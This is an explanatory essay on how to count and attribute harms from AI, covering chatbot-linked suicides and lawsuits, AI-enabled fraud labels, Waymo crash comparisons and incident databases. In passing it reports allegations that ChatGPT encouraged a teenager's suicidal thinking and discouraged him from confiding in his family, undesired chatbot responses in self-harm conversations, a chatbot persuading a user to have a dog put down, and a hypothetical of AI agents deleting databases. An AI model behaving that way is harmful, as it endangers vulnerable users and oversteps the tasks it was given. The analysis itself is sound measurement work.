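The case definition also includes the suspected cause. A patient who hadn't vaped could not be counted as a case, so the fact that every case had vaped is not evidence that vaping caused the illness. Investigators needed evidence from outside the count. Layden and colleagues, who described the Illinois and Wisconsin patients in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, found that the rate of visits to Illinois emergency departments for severe respiratory illness was twice as high from June to August 2019 as in the same months of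 2018. Blount and colleagues (2020) then found vitamin E acetate, an additive in some cannabis vaping products, in lung fluid from 48 of 51 patients and none of 99 healthy people.

US hospitals received a code for vaping-related disorders in April 2020, after the outbreak had largely subsided. A chart built from that code would therefore miss most of the outbreak and wrongly show the harm starting in 2020.

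People who count harms from AI also have to write such definitions. Mengesha and colleagues suggest specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. They also recommend checking how many cases narrowly fail to qualify. For example, if a definition covers only teenagers who died by suicide, and a database contains few such cases but many involving adults or suicide attempts, the definition may be too narrow to be useful.

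### Chatbots and suicide

The fact that someone used a chatbot before dying by suicide is not evidence that the chatbot caused the death. If 50 million people in the United States use a chatbot every week and die by suicide at about the national rate of 15 per 100,000 a year, about 7,500 of them will die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimate that chatbots had 243 million weekly US users in total in December 2025, though this may count people who use several services more than once. At the same rate, that would mean more than 36,000 suicides a year.

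A conversation about suicide is better evidence that a chatbot contributed to a death than chatbot use alone, but some users who die by suicide would have had such a conversation even if the chatbot did them no harm. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Among 50 million users, that is 75,000 people a week, who are at high risk whether or not they use a chatbot. If one in ten of the 7,500 users who died by suicide had told the chatbot about their intentions, 750 deaths would have followed such a conversation even if the chatbot had caused none of them.

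A reviewer needs to know how the chatbot responded and what the person would have done without it. The responses are often on record, but it is much harder to establish what the person would have done otherwise, and this question is central to families' lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that April, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its answer to the lawsuit that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT. Both claims could be true. A history of suicidal thoughts makes it more plausible that a person would have died without the chatbot, but it doesn't rule out that the chatbot's replies caused or hastened the death.

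Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, got further. She sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle her case and several others. Settlements can compensate families and change products, but they don't establish whether the chatbots caused the harm. Lawsuits are also a poor way to count harms, since they depend on a family finding the conversations and a lawyer taking the case.

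Public databases give very different totals, depending on what they count as a case. Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases from 2025 in the AI Incident Database. The language model they used for the search also counted entries that described a general pattern, which brought the year's total to between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Almost all of these came from two such entries, one of them based on OpenAI's own statistics. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general reports, three cases remained, in which four people were harmed.

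If chatbots caused 200 suicides a year in the United States, nobody would notice them in the national total. According to the CDC, the country had 45,979 suicides in 2020, 48,183 in 2021, 49,476 in 2022 and 49,316 in 2023. The total rose by 2,204 in 2021 and by 1,293 in 2022. Even if only chance affected the total, it would have a standard deviation of about 220.

**(b) Comparing users with non-users** removes the changes that affect everyone, but it requires the two groups to have almost the same background risk. A 3% difference in that risk would amount to 225 deaths among the 50 million users, more than the harm in question. American men die by suicide about four times as often as women, so a 3% difference would arise if 52.5% of users were men instead of 50%. An analyst can adjust for sex and age, but it is much harder to adjust for loneliness or depression, which may lead people to use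 chatbots.

**(c) Even a randomised trial would probably miss the effect.** If a researcher took the chatbot away from a random half of the 50 million users for a year, there would be about 3,750 suicides in that half and 3,850 in the half that kept it. The difference of 100 is only slightly larger than its standard deviation of 87, which is too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

A randomized trial would be more likely to detect the harm if it were concentrated in people who have disclosed suicidal thoughts. Suppose those users would have 1,000 suicides a year anyway and all 200 extra deaths occur among them. If half of them were randomly assigned to go without the chatbot, there would be about 500 deaths in that group and 600 in the other, a difference of three standard deviations. Nobody could ethically run such a trial with death as the outcome and a chatbot suspected of causing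 it. But companies often introduce safeguards gradually, and if they linked their records to death registers, comparing users who had received a safeguard with users who hadn't yet could provide similar evidence, though only about the effect of the safeguard and not of chatbots as a whole.

Case review can identify a single death that a chatbot clearly encouraged, but it can't show how many others never came to light, or how many people a chatbot talked out of suicide. An estimate of excess deaths would reflect all of these, but the net effect would probably have to exceed a thousand deaths a year to be detectable, so the absence of a visible rise in suicides is no evidence that chatbots are safe. The documented cases are good reason to take the harm seriously and to change how chatbots respond, but they don't support an estimate of annual deaths.

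### A new box on the form

Fraud and cybercrime statistics raise a different problem, because the crimes are old and only the label is new. Suppose a police force receives 10,000 fraud reports every year, and criminals use AI in 500 of the frauds. The force then adds a box to its form that asks whether the offender used AI. In the first year, victims tick it in 40% of the frauds that did involve AI and, by mistake, in 3% of those that didn't. A year later, after many news stories about cloned voices, these shares have risen to 60% and 6%:

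| Year | Frauds involving AI | Correct labels | Mistaken labels | Frauds labelled "AI-enabled" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the box | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First year | 500 | 200 | 285 | 485 |
| Second year | 500 | 300 | 570 | 870 |

The statistics show AI-enabled fraud rising from zero and then growing by 79%, although neither fraud nor the use of AI has changed. Most of the frauds labelled AI-enabled did not involve AI, because frauds without AI are so much more common that the ones mislabelled as AI-enabled outnumber the ones labelled correctly.

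Correctly labeling a fraud as AI-enabled doesn't show that AI caused the loss. Without AI, the criminal might have sent a clumsier email, and the victim might have believed that too. If AI replaces older methods without adding victims or increasing losses, the number of AI-enabled frauds rises while the harm from fraud stays the same. Analysts should therefore also compare total fraud with a baseline that allows for its earlier growth. Like total suicides, though, total fraud can hide a small real effect.

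Exposure is also hard to measure. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose their activity and failed attacks go unreported. They could classify the trend in voice-cloning fraud only by using the general population as the exposed group, which they call a rather weak denominator. The number of people criminals targeted would be a better one, but nobody knows it.

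Researchers who code incidents themselves also need rules for doubtful cases. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 public incidents involving AI that generates text, images, audio or video. When a report didn't establish whether anyone had been harmed, they coded the worst case they could imagine. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they assumed that the decision was wrong and that the owner suffered badly. This rule suits their aim of cataloguing what can go wrong, but a count of actual harms based on the same codes would be too high.

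The best check on a new label is to apply the old and new rules to the same records, as Harteloh did with death certificates. The WHO's instruction gave a count of COVID-19 deaths 1.91 times as high as the strictest of the regular coding rules did, and an analyst could use that ratio to compare figures from before and after a change of rule. A police force could apply the new rule to a sample of fraud reports from before the box existed. This works only if the old reports contain enough detail, and victims may not have mentioned AI if nobody asked about it.

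When the old reports contain too little information, counts in the other categories can still help. Harteloh notes that many death certificates listed COVID-19 as the cause instead of dementia or chronic lung disease, so deaths from those illnesses seemed to fall. If AI-enabled fraud rises by 400 cases while ordinary impersonation fraud falls by about 400, most likely either the same crimes are being recorded in a new category or criminals have switched tools.

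## Choosing a measure of exposure and a comparison technology

Dividing harms by exposure separates a more dangerous technology from a more widely used one, but the choice of exposure measure can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a company replaces its coding assistant with an agent that works faster and needs less supervision:

| | Assistant | Agent | Incidents per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 150 | |
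| Users | 1 million | 1 million | up 50% |
| Hours of use | 20 million | 15 million | doubled |
| Tasks completed | 50 million | 150 million | halved |

The agent looks worse per user and per hour but better per task. Someone deciding whether to give the agent a particular task needs the rate per task, while an insurer that charges per user needs the rate per user. Total harm has risen by 50% whichever rate they use.

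### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless cars are the best-measured case, because US regulators require operators to report crashes and one operator, Waymo, also publishes its mileage. The latest comparison from outside the company is *Rise of the machines*, a July 2026 preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

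| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The overall figure does not reflect the mix of cities, even though more than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix and human drivers' miles were spread differently. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's miles there gives about 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer. The figures for single cities are much less certain. In San Francisco, allowing for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from a few percent to nearly 60%.

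The researchers left out freeways, where Waymo didn't yet drive without a human driver. But the human figures cover each whole urban area, and Waymo served only part of it. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has mileage by speed limit, so the researchers couldn't adjust for this difference in roads. The direction of the bias isn't obvious, since slow streets have more junctions per mile but crashes there do less damage.

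### Crashes that humans don't report

The most important choice in the study is how to account for differences in reporting. Human drivers fail to report around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot.

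One solution is to add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human side. This assumes that the crashes people keep quiet about resemble the minor ones that Waymo reports. Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor crashes from Waymo's side. They read each report and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its doors. At least two of the three authors had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. The result depends heavily on where they drew the line:

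| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All driverless crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Clearly or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row unfairly compares every scrape involving a Waymo with only the crashes that human drivers reported. But it shows how someone could use the same data to argue that Waymo is more dangerous.

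Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. That is true, but Waymo would match the human rate only if 139 of the 308 excluded crashes (45%) should have been counted as reportable.

Two checks suggest a smaller error. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* used a language model to apply a similar written test, and it rated 26.8% of crashes as possibly reportable, against 21.6% in the IIHS study. Raising Waymo's count in proportion gives about 79 crashes, 61% below the human rate. The other check uses police involvement. The reports noted it for 16% of the crashes coded as not reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the clear ones. Those shares imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes coded for all companies, more than the 159 counted as possibly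 reportable, although Teoh and colleagues take the shares as a sign that their method overcounts Waymo's crashes. For Waymo's driverless crashes, the same shares give about 83, or 59% below the human rate. A reduction of around 60% seems as defensible as one of 68%.

The study is independent of Waymo, but it relies on crash reports written by operators and mileage supplied by Waymo. Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage threefold to explain the whole gap. Waymo's own researchers publish larger reductions for severe crashes, and their *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) also matched the type of vehicle. Waymo claims 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries through March 2026, and its newest figure, reported in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), is 95%. Severe crashes are harder to leave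 unreported, but there are far fewer of them.

Deaths are rarer still. At the human rate, there would be about one fatal crash in 50 million miles. Waymo had none in the IIHS study, but that would happen by chance about a third of the time even if its cars were no safer than human drivers. Zipper (2026) is sceptical of the Economist's conclusion that robotaxis "are almost certainly saving lives", and these data can't show who is right. They also can't show whether cyclists are safer. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, 19% above the human rate, but the interval runs from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate.

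### Empty cars

Waymo's cars in California drive 0.71 miles empty for every mile with a passenger, according to a study of robotaxis reported by Streetsblog NYC (2026). If that ratio holds in all four cities, 1.28 crashes per million vehicle miles is about 2.2 per million miles with a passenger. The human rate stays near 4.06, because the driver of a private car is usually the person who wants to travel. Counting only miles with a passenger therefore shrinks the gap between Waymo's rate and the human rate from 68% to 46%.

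Empty cars also lower injury figures. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but 31 of its 64 crashed cars had nobody inside. For crashes above a fixed level of severity, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports injuries in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless car was occupied, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of that gap. An analyst who wants to know how many people get hurt should leave this advantage in, because empty seats do prevent injuries, but it is better to take it out when judging how well the software drives.

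### Which human drivers?

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or driving an old car. The age of the car seems to make little difference to the comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, it had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

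Professional drivers are a more contentious comparison. The advocacy group Open Plans and researchers at Hunter College warned in *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* that robotaxis may have serious crashes more often than the city's for-hire drivers. Gothamist reported that Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury was 1.5 times theirs. According to City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, Waymo had three such crashes in 220 million miles nationwide, while New York's for-hire cars had 16 in 1.75 billion miles. That is 0.014 per million miles for Waymo (95% interval 0.003 to 0.040) and 0.009 for the for-hire cars (0.005 to 0.015). For crashes with any injury, the same report found 0.71 per million miles for Waymo and 2.15 for the for-hire cars, so the ranking depends on which outcome is used.

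City Journal replies that the for-hire figure counts only injuries that threaten life or cause lasting impairment. That would explain why the for-hire fleet had 16 serious crashes and 15 fatal ones, while the whole city, under a broader definition, had about 13 serious crashes for every fatal one. At the city's ratio, the for-hire fleet would have had about 190 serious crashes, which would make Waymo roughly eight times safer. But this correction raises only the for-hire count, and Waymo's count may also be too narrow, since two of its three serious crashes were fatal.

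In one of the three crashes, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light when a Tesla doing 98 mph hit the line of cars, killing someone in another vehicle (Miller 2026, *"Man bites dog" comes for robotaxis*). Removing that crash would be fair only if the analyst also removed crashes in which New York's drivers were stopped. With only three crashes, each such decision changes the rate by a third. The comparison is also between different cities, since Waymo has no passenger service in New York.

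### Comparing crashes without mileage

Cruise, another operator, had 41 possibly reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS data, but nobody outside the company can calculate its crash rate without its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. But a smaller share doesn't prove a lower rate. If other drivers rear-ended driverless cars twice as often, the share of single-vehicle crashes would fall without any improvement in driving.

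The paper also uses quasi-induced exposure, a method that estimates exposure from the crashes themselves. Every two-car rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car, so human drivers as a group strike as often as they are struck. Driverless cars struck another vehicle 0.12 times for each time another vehicle struck them. If being struck depends only on how much a car is on the road, driverless cars hit the car in front about 88% less often than human drivers do.

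Abrupt braking would break that assumption by causing other drivers to hit the driverless car more often. Waymo's cars struck another car in two crashes and were struck in 13, a ratio of 0.15. The mileage data provide a check on this ratio. Per mile, Waymo's cars struck others 91% less often than human drivers did and were struck 40% less often, although the second difference could be due to chance. So there is no sign that Waymo looked safer than it was because its cars were struck too often.

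### Conversations about self-harm

Chatbots have no equivalent of published mileage. Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods, then compare how fast each has grown. They classify the trend as "mitigating" if exposure grows while the harm rate falls, "escalating" if both grow, and "unclassifiable" if the evidence can't establish the direction.

In the paper's self-harm case, described earlier, US conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million between 2024 and 2025, and harmful responses, which the paper calls undesired, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The rate of harmful responses fell from 60% to 33% of conversations, or to about 0.56 of its former level. The paper prints this calculation as "3/1.7 = 0.55", but 3/1.7 is about 1.8. The fraction should be 1.7/3, and the conclusion that the rate fell is still right.

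The inputs come mostly from one company:

- The estimate uses OpenAI's October 2025 figure for users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% a week, for every week of both years.
- OpenAI tested its models on conversations it considered challenging. From these tests the researchers infer that 60% of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
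- The estimate applies both figures to all other chatbots, although ChatGPT's share of traffic fell from about 75% to 60%.

If the true share were 0.10% rather than 0.15% in both years, conversations and undesired responses would both be a third lower, and the rate would be unchanged. The estimated fall in the rate is based entirely on OpenAI's tests. If ordinary conversations are easier to handle than the test cases, the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are too high. If the newer models improved less in real use than in the tests, the rate fell by less than estimated.

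Testing other companies' chatbots matters too. Suppose they handled 35% of the 2025 conversations and didn't improve at all. The overall rate of undesired responses would then be about 43% instead of 33%, for a total of 5.1 million. The rate would still have fallen, but total harm would have more than doubled.

The researchers assumed that each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. In their simulation, the rate fell noticeably in about 82% of cases and rose in about 14%. They then deliberately moved more weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction was in doubt, which gave final weights of 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". The weight for "mitigating" is therefore lower than the simulated probability that the rate fell.

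The weights also depend on judgement. If the harm figures could be wrong by a factor of three, "unclassifiable" would rise to about 49% and "mitigating" would fall to 39%. But the simulation draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a response rate. An error in the number of users would affect both and cancel out, so the simulation overstates this part of the uncertainty.

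A simulation can also miss a change in how incidents are recorded. Mengesha and colleagues give driverless cars a 91% weight for "mitigating" because the rate of reported incidents fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. But Teoh and colleagues note that regulators raised the reporting threshold on 16 June 2025. If 60% of that year's estimated 187 million miles came after the change, and the new rule removed 70% of reports, a crash rate unchanged from 2024 would produce about 1,020 reported incidents, close to the actual count of 1,021. The 60% and 70% are illustrative, but 78% of the crashes in the IIHS study were too minor for a reasonable person to report. Much of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the new rule.

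### When someone intends the harm

Exposure is much harder to measure for deliberate attacks, since most failed attempts stay hidden. Mengesha and colleagues found that 87% of the security incidents recorded at large financial firms in one year, and 96% in the next, were successful breaches. Attackers almost certainly fail far more often than that, so we can't tell from the records whether AI has made each attack more likely to succeed.

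AI can also increase exposure. Suppose scammers phone 1 million people and 10,000 lose money. The next year, cheap automated voices let them phone 10 million people, and 50,000 lose money. The harm per call has halved, but there are five times as many victims. Dividing by calls would show whether people are getting better at recognising scams, but it would be a misleading measure of AI's harm, because AI made the additional calls possible.

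Dividing by the population avoids this problem but doesn't show whether attempts became more common or more convincing. The number of US adults online has stayed at about 249 million since 2023, while complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Complaints per adult rose by about half, though these include complaints about fraud that didn't involve AI. The researchers suspect that attempts using deepfakes grew even faster, but they had no usable count of those attempts.

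### Net harm

A technology's net harm is the harm it causes minus the harm it prevents by replacing something else. If every Waymo mile in the IIHS study had replaced a mile of average human driving, there would have been 64 crashes instead of about 203, a net harm of about minus 139 crashes. But a robotaxi can also replace a train journey, or make a trip that nobody would otherwise have taken. An April article in Streetsblog NYC (2026) argues against judging robotaxis by safety per mile alone, because they may draw New Yorkers away from public transport, which it describes as 95% safer than vehicles.

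At the rates in the study, Waymo reduces crashes only if each mile it drives replaces at least 0.32 miles of human driving. With California's share of empty miles, 100 Waymo miles include about 58 with passengers. If all those passengers would have driven themselves, crashes fall by 46%. If fewer than about 54% of the passenger miles replace private driving, and the rest replace travel with no crash risk, crashes rise even though each robotaxi mile is safer. The comparison is more favourable when Waymo replaces taxis. City Journal reports that New York's yellow taxis drive 1.43 empty miles for every mile with a passenger, so a Waymo could carry the same passengers with fewer total miles.

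For chatbots, the comparison is what people would have done without one, such as calling a helpline, searching the web or telling nobody. The 4 million undesired responses in 2025 are therefore a gross figure. In the other 8 million conversations, the chatbot responded as OpenAI's tests require, and some of those responses may have prevented harm. Neither incident reports nor response tests measure that benefit.

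## Using incident counts when there is no earlier record

Some harms have neither an earlier record nor a usable measure of exposure, which leaves only a count of incidents. That count can be treated as an estimate of harm only if the technology caused each harm and somebody was already looking for such events before the count began to rise. The reasoning is that nobody could lose money to a cloned voice, for example, before voice cloning existed, so the baseline is zero and every incident is excess.

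### When the baseline is really zero

Suppose the staff of several companies accidentally delete 12 important databases a year. The companies then give part of the work to AI agents, and in the next year agents delete 9 databases and staff delete 5. Agents had never deleted anything before, so the baseline for deletions by agents is zero and all 9 count as excess. But the companies lost 14 databases in total, an excess of only 2, because the agents had taken over work in which people also made mistakes.

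Wrong attributions can inflate even the count of deletions by agents, just as mistaken labels inflate the count of AI-enabled frauds. An analyst can check for this by applying the same search and the same rules to a period before the technology existed. Any incidents found in that period are false positives.

An incident count also starts near zero if nobody was recording incidents at the time. The AI Incident Database launched in 2020, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It includes incidents from earlier years only because somebody went back and found them. The Decoder's *Incidents of AI misuse are rapidly increasing* (2023) said of another database that tracking had improved as awareness grew, so older incidents may be underreported. A chart that climbs from almost nothing in 2012 therefore reflects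 a growing search for incidents as well as any growth in harm.

### How an event gets into a database

An event has to pass six stages before it appears in a public count, and each stage misses different people:

| Stage | What has to happen | Who is missed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | Job applicants who never learn that software rejected them unfairly |
| Attribution | Someone connects the harm with AI | Scam victims who can't tell that a voice was synthetic |
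| Recording | Someone writes it down | Users who close the window and move on |
| Disclosure | The record becomes public | Customers whose complaints stay inside the company |
| Capture | A database finds the public account | People in places with little press coverage |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | People harmed gradually, with no single event to enter |

If half of the harms that reach each stage get through it, about 16 out of 1,000 end up in the database. If 60% get through each stage, about 47 do, so the count roughly triples with no additional harm.

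Companies are often the first to know about a failure, but they have reasons not to record or disclose it. A written record of harms can become evidence in a lawsuit, as McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, says that companies and governments have not shared their own incident data in the way he had hoped eight years earlier. Many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without the word "harm".

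Legal duties to report do not fill the gap. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of some serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues note that no authority has to combine or publish them. California's law covers only a few leading developers and the most serious events, and it doesn't require public disclosure. So a country could have a complete official record without any change in the public count.

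The remaining source is the press. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, as saying that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of those to the database. Mengesha and colleagues expect news-based databases to contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse harms.

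### How the two main databases count

Human editors run the AI Incident Database. They check that each submission meets a threshold of AI involvement and merge reports of the same event into one incident. Stanford HAI considers the resulting records higher in quality, but notes that the process is slow and favours English-language media and prominent cases.

The OECD's monitor is automatic. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how it works:

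1. A commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. The monitor takes the events tagged with AI-related concepts, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, hazards, which could plausibly have caused it, and unrelated events.
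3. The models then classify the individual articles, and the most common verdict among them decides the event's label.
4. The system compares each new event with the ten most similar ones in the monitor, and a language model decides whether to merge them.

The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so a death reported in March, a lawsuit over it in August and a settlement in January could become three entries. Such duplication is probably one reason Mengesha and colleagues reduced 77 OECD entries on chatbots and self-harm to three cases.

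Stanford HAI gives the OECD monitor's peak as 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month. The AI Incident Database recorded about 30 a month in 2025. The eleven-fold difference is little help in judging which count is closer to the truth, because the monitor searches in many languages, may count a case several times, and includes hazards in its published totals. The OECD's page gives the rate of incidents and hazards as around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another, and the monthly totals fit only the lower figure. The OECD also replaced its method in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older entries, so a change in the count across that date may come from the new method.

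An entry in either database is a poor unit of harm. Booth reports an estimate that the chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour in early 2026, or about 160,000 a day. A database could record all of these images as one incident.

Counting serious incidents is also difficult because people disagree about what is serious. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the harm in ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for regulatory risk. Ten incidents are too few to estimate either number precisely, but a yearly count of "severe" incidents could clearly depend on who rated them.

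### What 149, 233 and 362 can mean

The most widely quoted counts come from Stanford HAI's AI Index, which takes them from the AI Incident Database: 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* originally gave 123 for 2023, but *The 2025 AI Index Report* described the 2024 count as a 56.4% increase, which implies a revised figure of 149.

| Year of the incidents | First published count | Count a year later |
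|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 123 | 149 |
| 2024 | 233 | 233 |
| 2025 | 362 | not yet available |

The 56% increase therefore compares a new count for 2024 with a revised count for 2023 that included an extra year of late reports. Comparing first published counts gives a rise of 89% in 2024 and 55% in 2025, so growth slowed instead of holding steady. The unchanged count of 233 in the 2026 edition is odd, because the database keeps adding incidents to past years (Our World in Data, *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2026). That edition may have repeated the old number.

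A count made soon after the period it covers can also suggest a fall in incidents. Surfshark (2024), a company that sells privacy software, found 87 incidents in the first half of 2023 and 36 in the second, and thought that companies had started to prevent them. It retrieved the data on 16 January 2024, before the editors added another 26 incidents to the year. Even if all 26 belonged to the second half, the count would still fall from 87 to 62, but we can't tell from the count whether prevention caused this.

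The rise from 233 to 362 is too large to be explained by chance, which would give the difference of 129 a standard deviation of about 24. But increases in use and reporting could explain it. If people used AI 30% more and each incident were 20% more likely to be recorded, the count would grow by 56% with no change in the harm rate. Atherton says that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny.

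The rising counts alone don't show that companies are deploying AI faster than they can assure its safety. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, read the counts as a sign of this, and they may be right.

The total also hides opposite trends in different categories. Booth reports that incidents of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. The fall in reports of discrimination might mean that software has become fairer or that editors no longer consider such stories newsworthy.

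The database can also influence the news. Abraham and colleagues report that one of its blog posts described deepfake-enabled fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline saying that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Stories like this may prompt people to submit more cases, which would raise the next count.

### A test against mandatory reports

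Driverless cars offer a way to test a news-based count, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days, even if it gets no news coverage. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the number of reported collisions reached 22.

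| Test | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the monthly counts | 0.123 | 1 if they moved together exactly |
| Best correlation after shifting the dates by up to six months | 0.199, at two months | within the range of chance |
| Months classified in the same phase | 15.3% | 9.7% by chance |
| Kappa for the phases | 0.062 | 0 by chance, 1 for perfect agreement |
| Breaks in the collision series that the database also showed | 2 of 5 | |

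The researchers assigned each month to one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion", based on the level and recent trend of the count. Kappa is calculated from the row above it: (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062. The breaks are months in which an algorithm detected a lasting change in the average. It found them in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024 in the collision reports, and in February 2021, October 2022 and November 2024 in the database.

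The researchers conclude that the database contains essentially no information about the phase shown by the mandatory reports, but several features of the test made a low score likely.

The two series did not cover the same vehicles or places. The collision reports come from companies testing driverless cars in California. The researchers do not describe restricting the database to those companies or to California for this comparison, and they say elsewhere that its incidents come from several jurisdictions. They remove Teslas, which a human driver supervises, only in a later analysis. Their series also includes allegations about how Tesla advertised its software and a 2017 incident involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. Even a complete database of such events would not match California's collisions month by month. A fair test would use only the California collisions of companies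 that had to report, and match them one by one across the two sources.

Collision reports include many minor scrapes that no newspaper would cover, so a database could capture newsworthy events reliably and still correlate poorly with all collisions.

Small numbers lowered the correlation further and made a value near 1 impossible. If the database had captured a random 7% or 8% of the collisions, it would have recorded somewhat less than one incident a month. With a standard deviation of about 5 in the monthly number of collisions, the expected correlation would then be only about 0.4. The observed correlation was lower, at 0.123, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.33.

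The kappa has a similar ceiling. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, so the researchers classified those months as "no evidenced occurrence". That phase never applied to California, so the two classifications could not match in those months. They matched in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about 8 expected by chance. For those 39 months alone, kappa is roughly 0.15, which is still poor.

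The two matching breaks are weak evidence of agreement. Every break in both series falls a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests that the algorithm considered only every fifth month. With about 14 dates to choose from, two or more matches would occur by chance roughly a quarter of the time. (There is also an error in the period covered. The researchers give it as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but report 85.)

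The case of Cruise is more convincing than any of these statistics. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, Cruise suspended its operations, and its collisions in the mandatory record dropped from 6–8 a month to almost none. The AI Incident Database did not show this drop. Its average rose slightly over the next six months, which the researchers attribute to heavy press coverage.

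The comparison also gives a rough upper limit on the database's coverage. California received 793 collision reports, and the database had 75 driverless-car incidents from anywhere since 2014. If all 75 were among the 793, the database would contain 9.5% of the collisions, so the true share must be lower.

Mileage data didn't make the incident count a reliable measure of danger. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database had 39 incidents against 23.4 million driverless miles in California, or 1.67 per million miles. Incidents per mile appeared to fall while the raw count stayed flat, which the researchers take as a sign that the incidents came from more driving rather than greater danger. However, the fall could easily be chance (p = 0.27), and the incident count includes places outside California, where the mileage was not counted.

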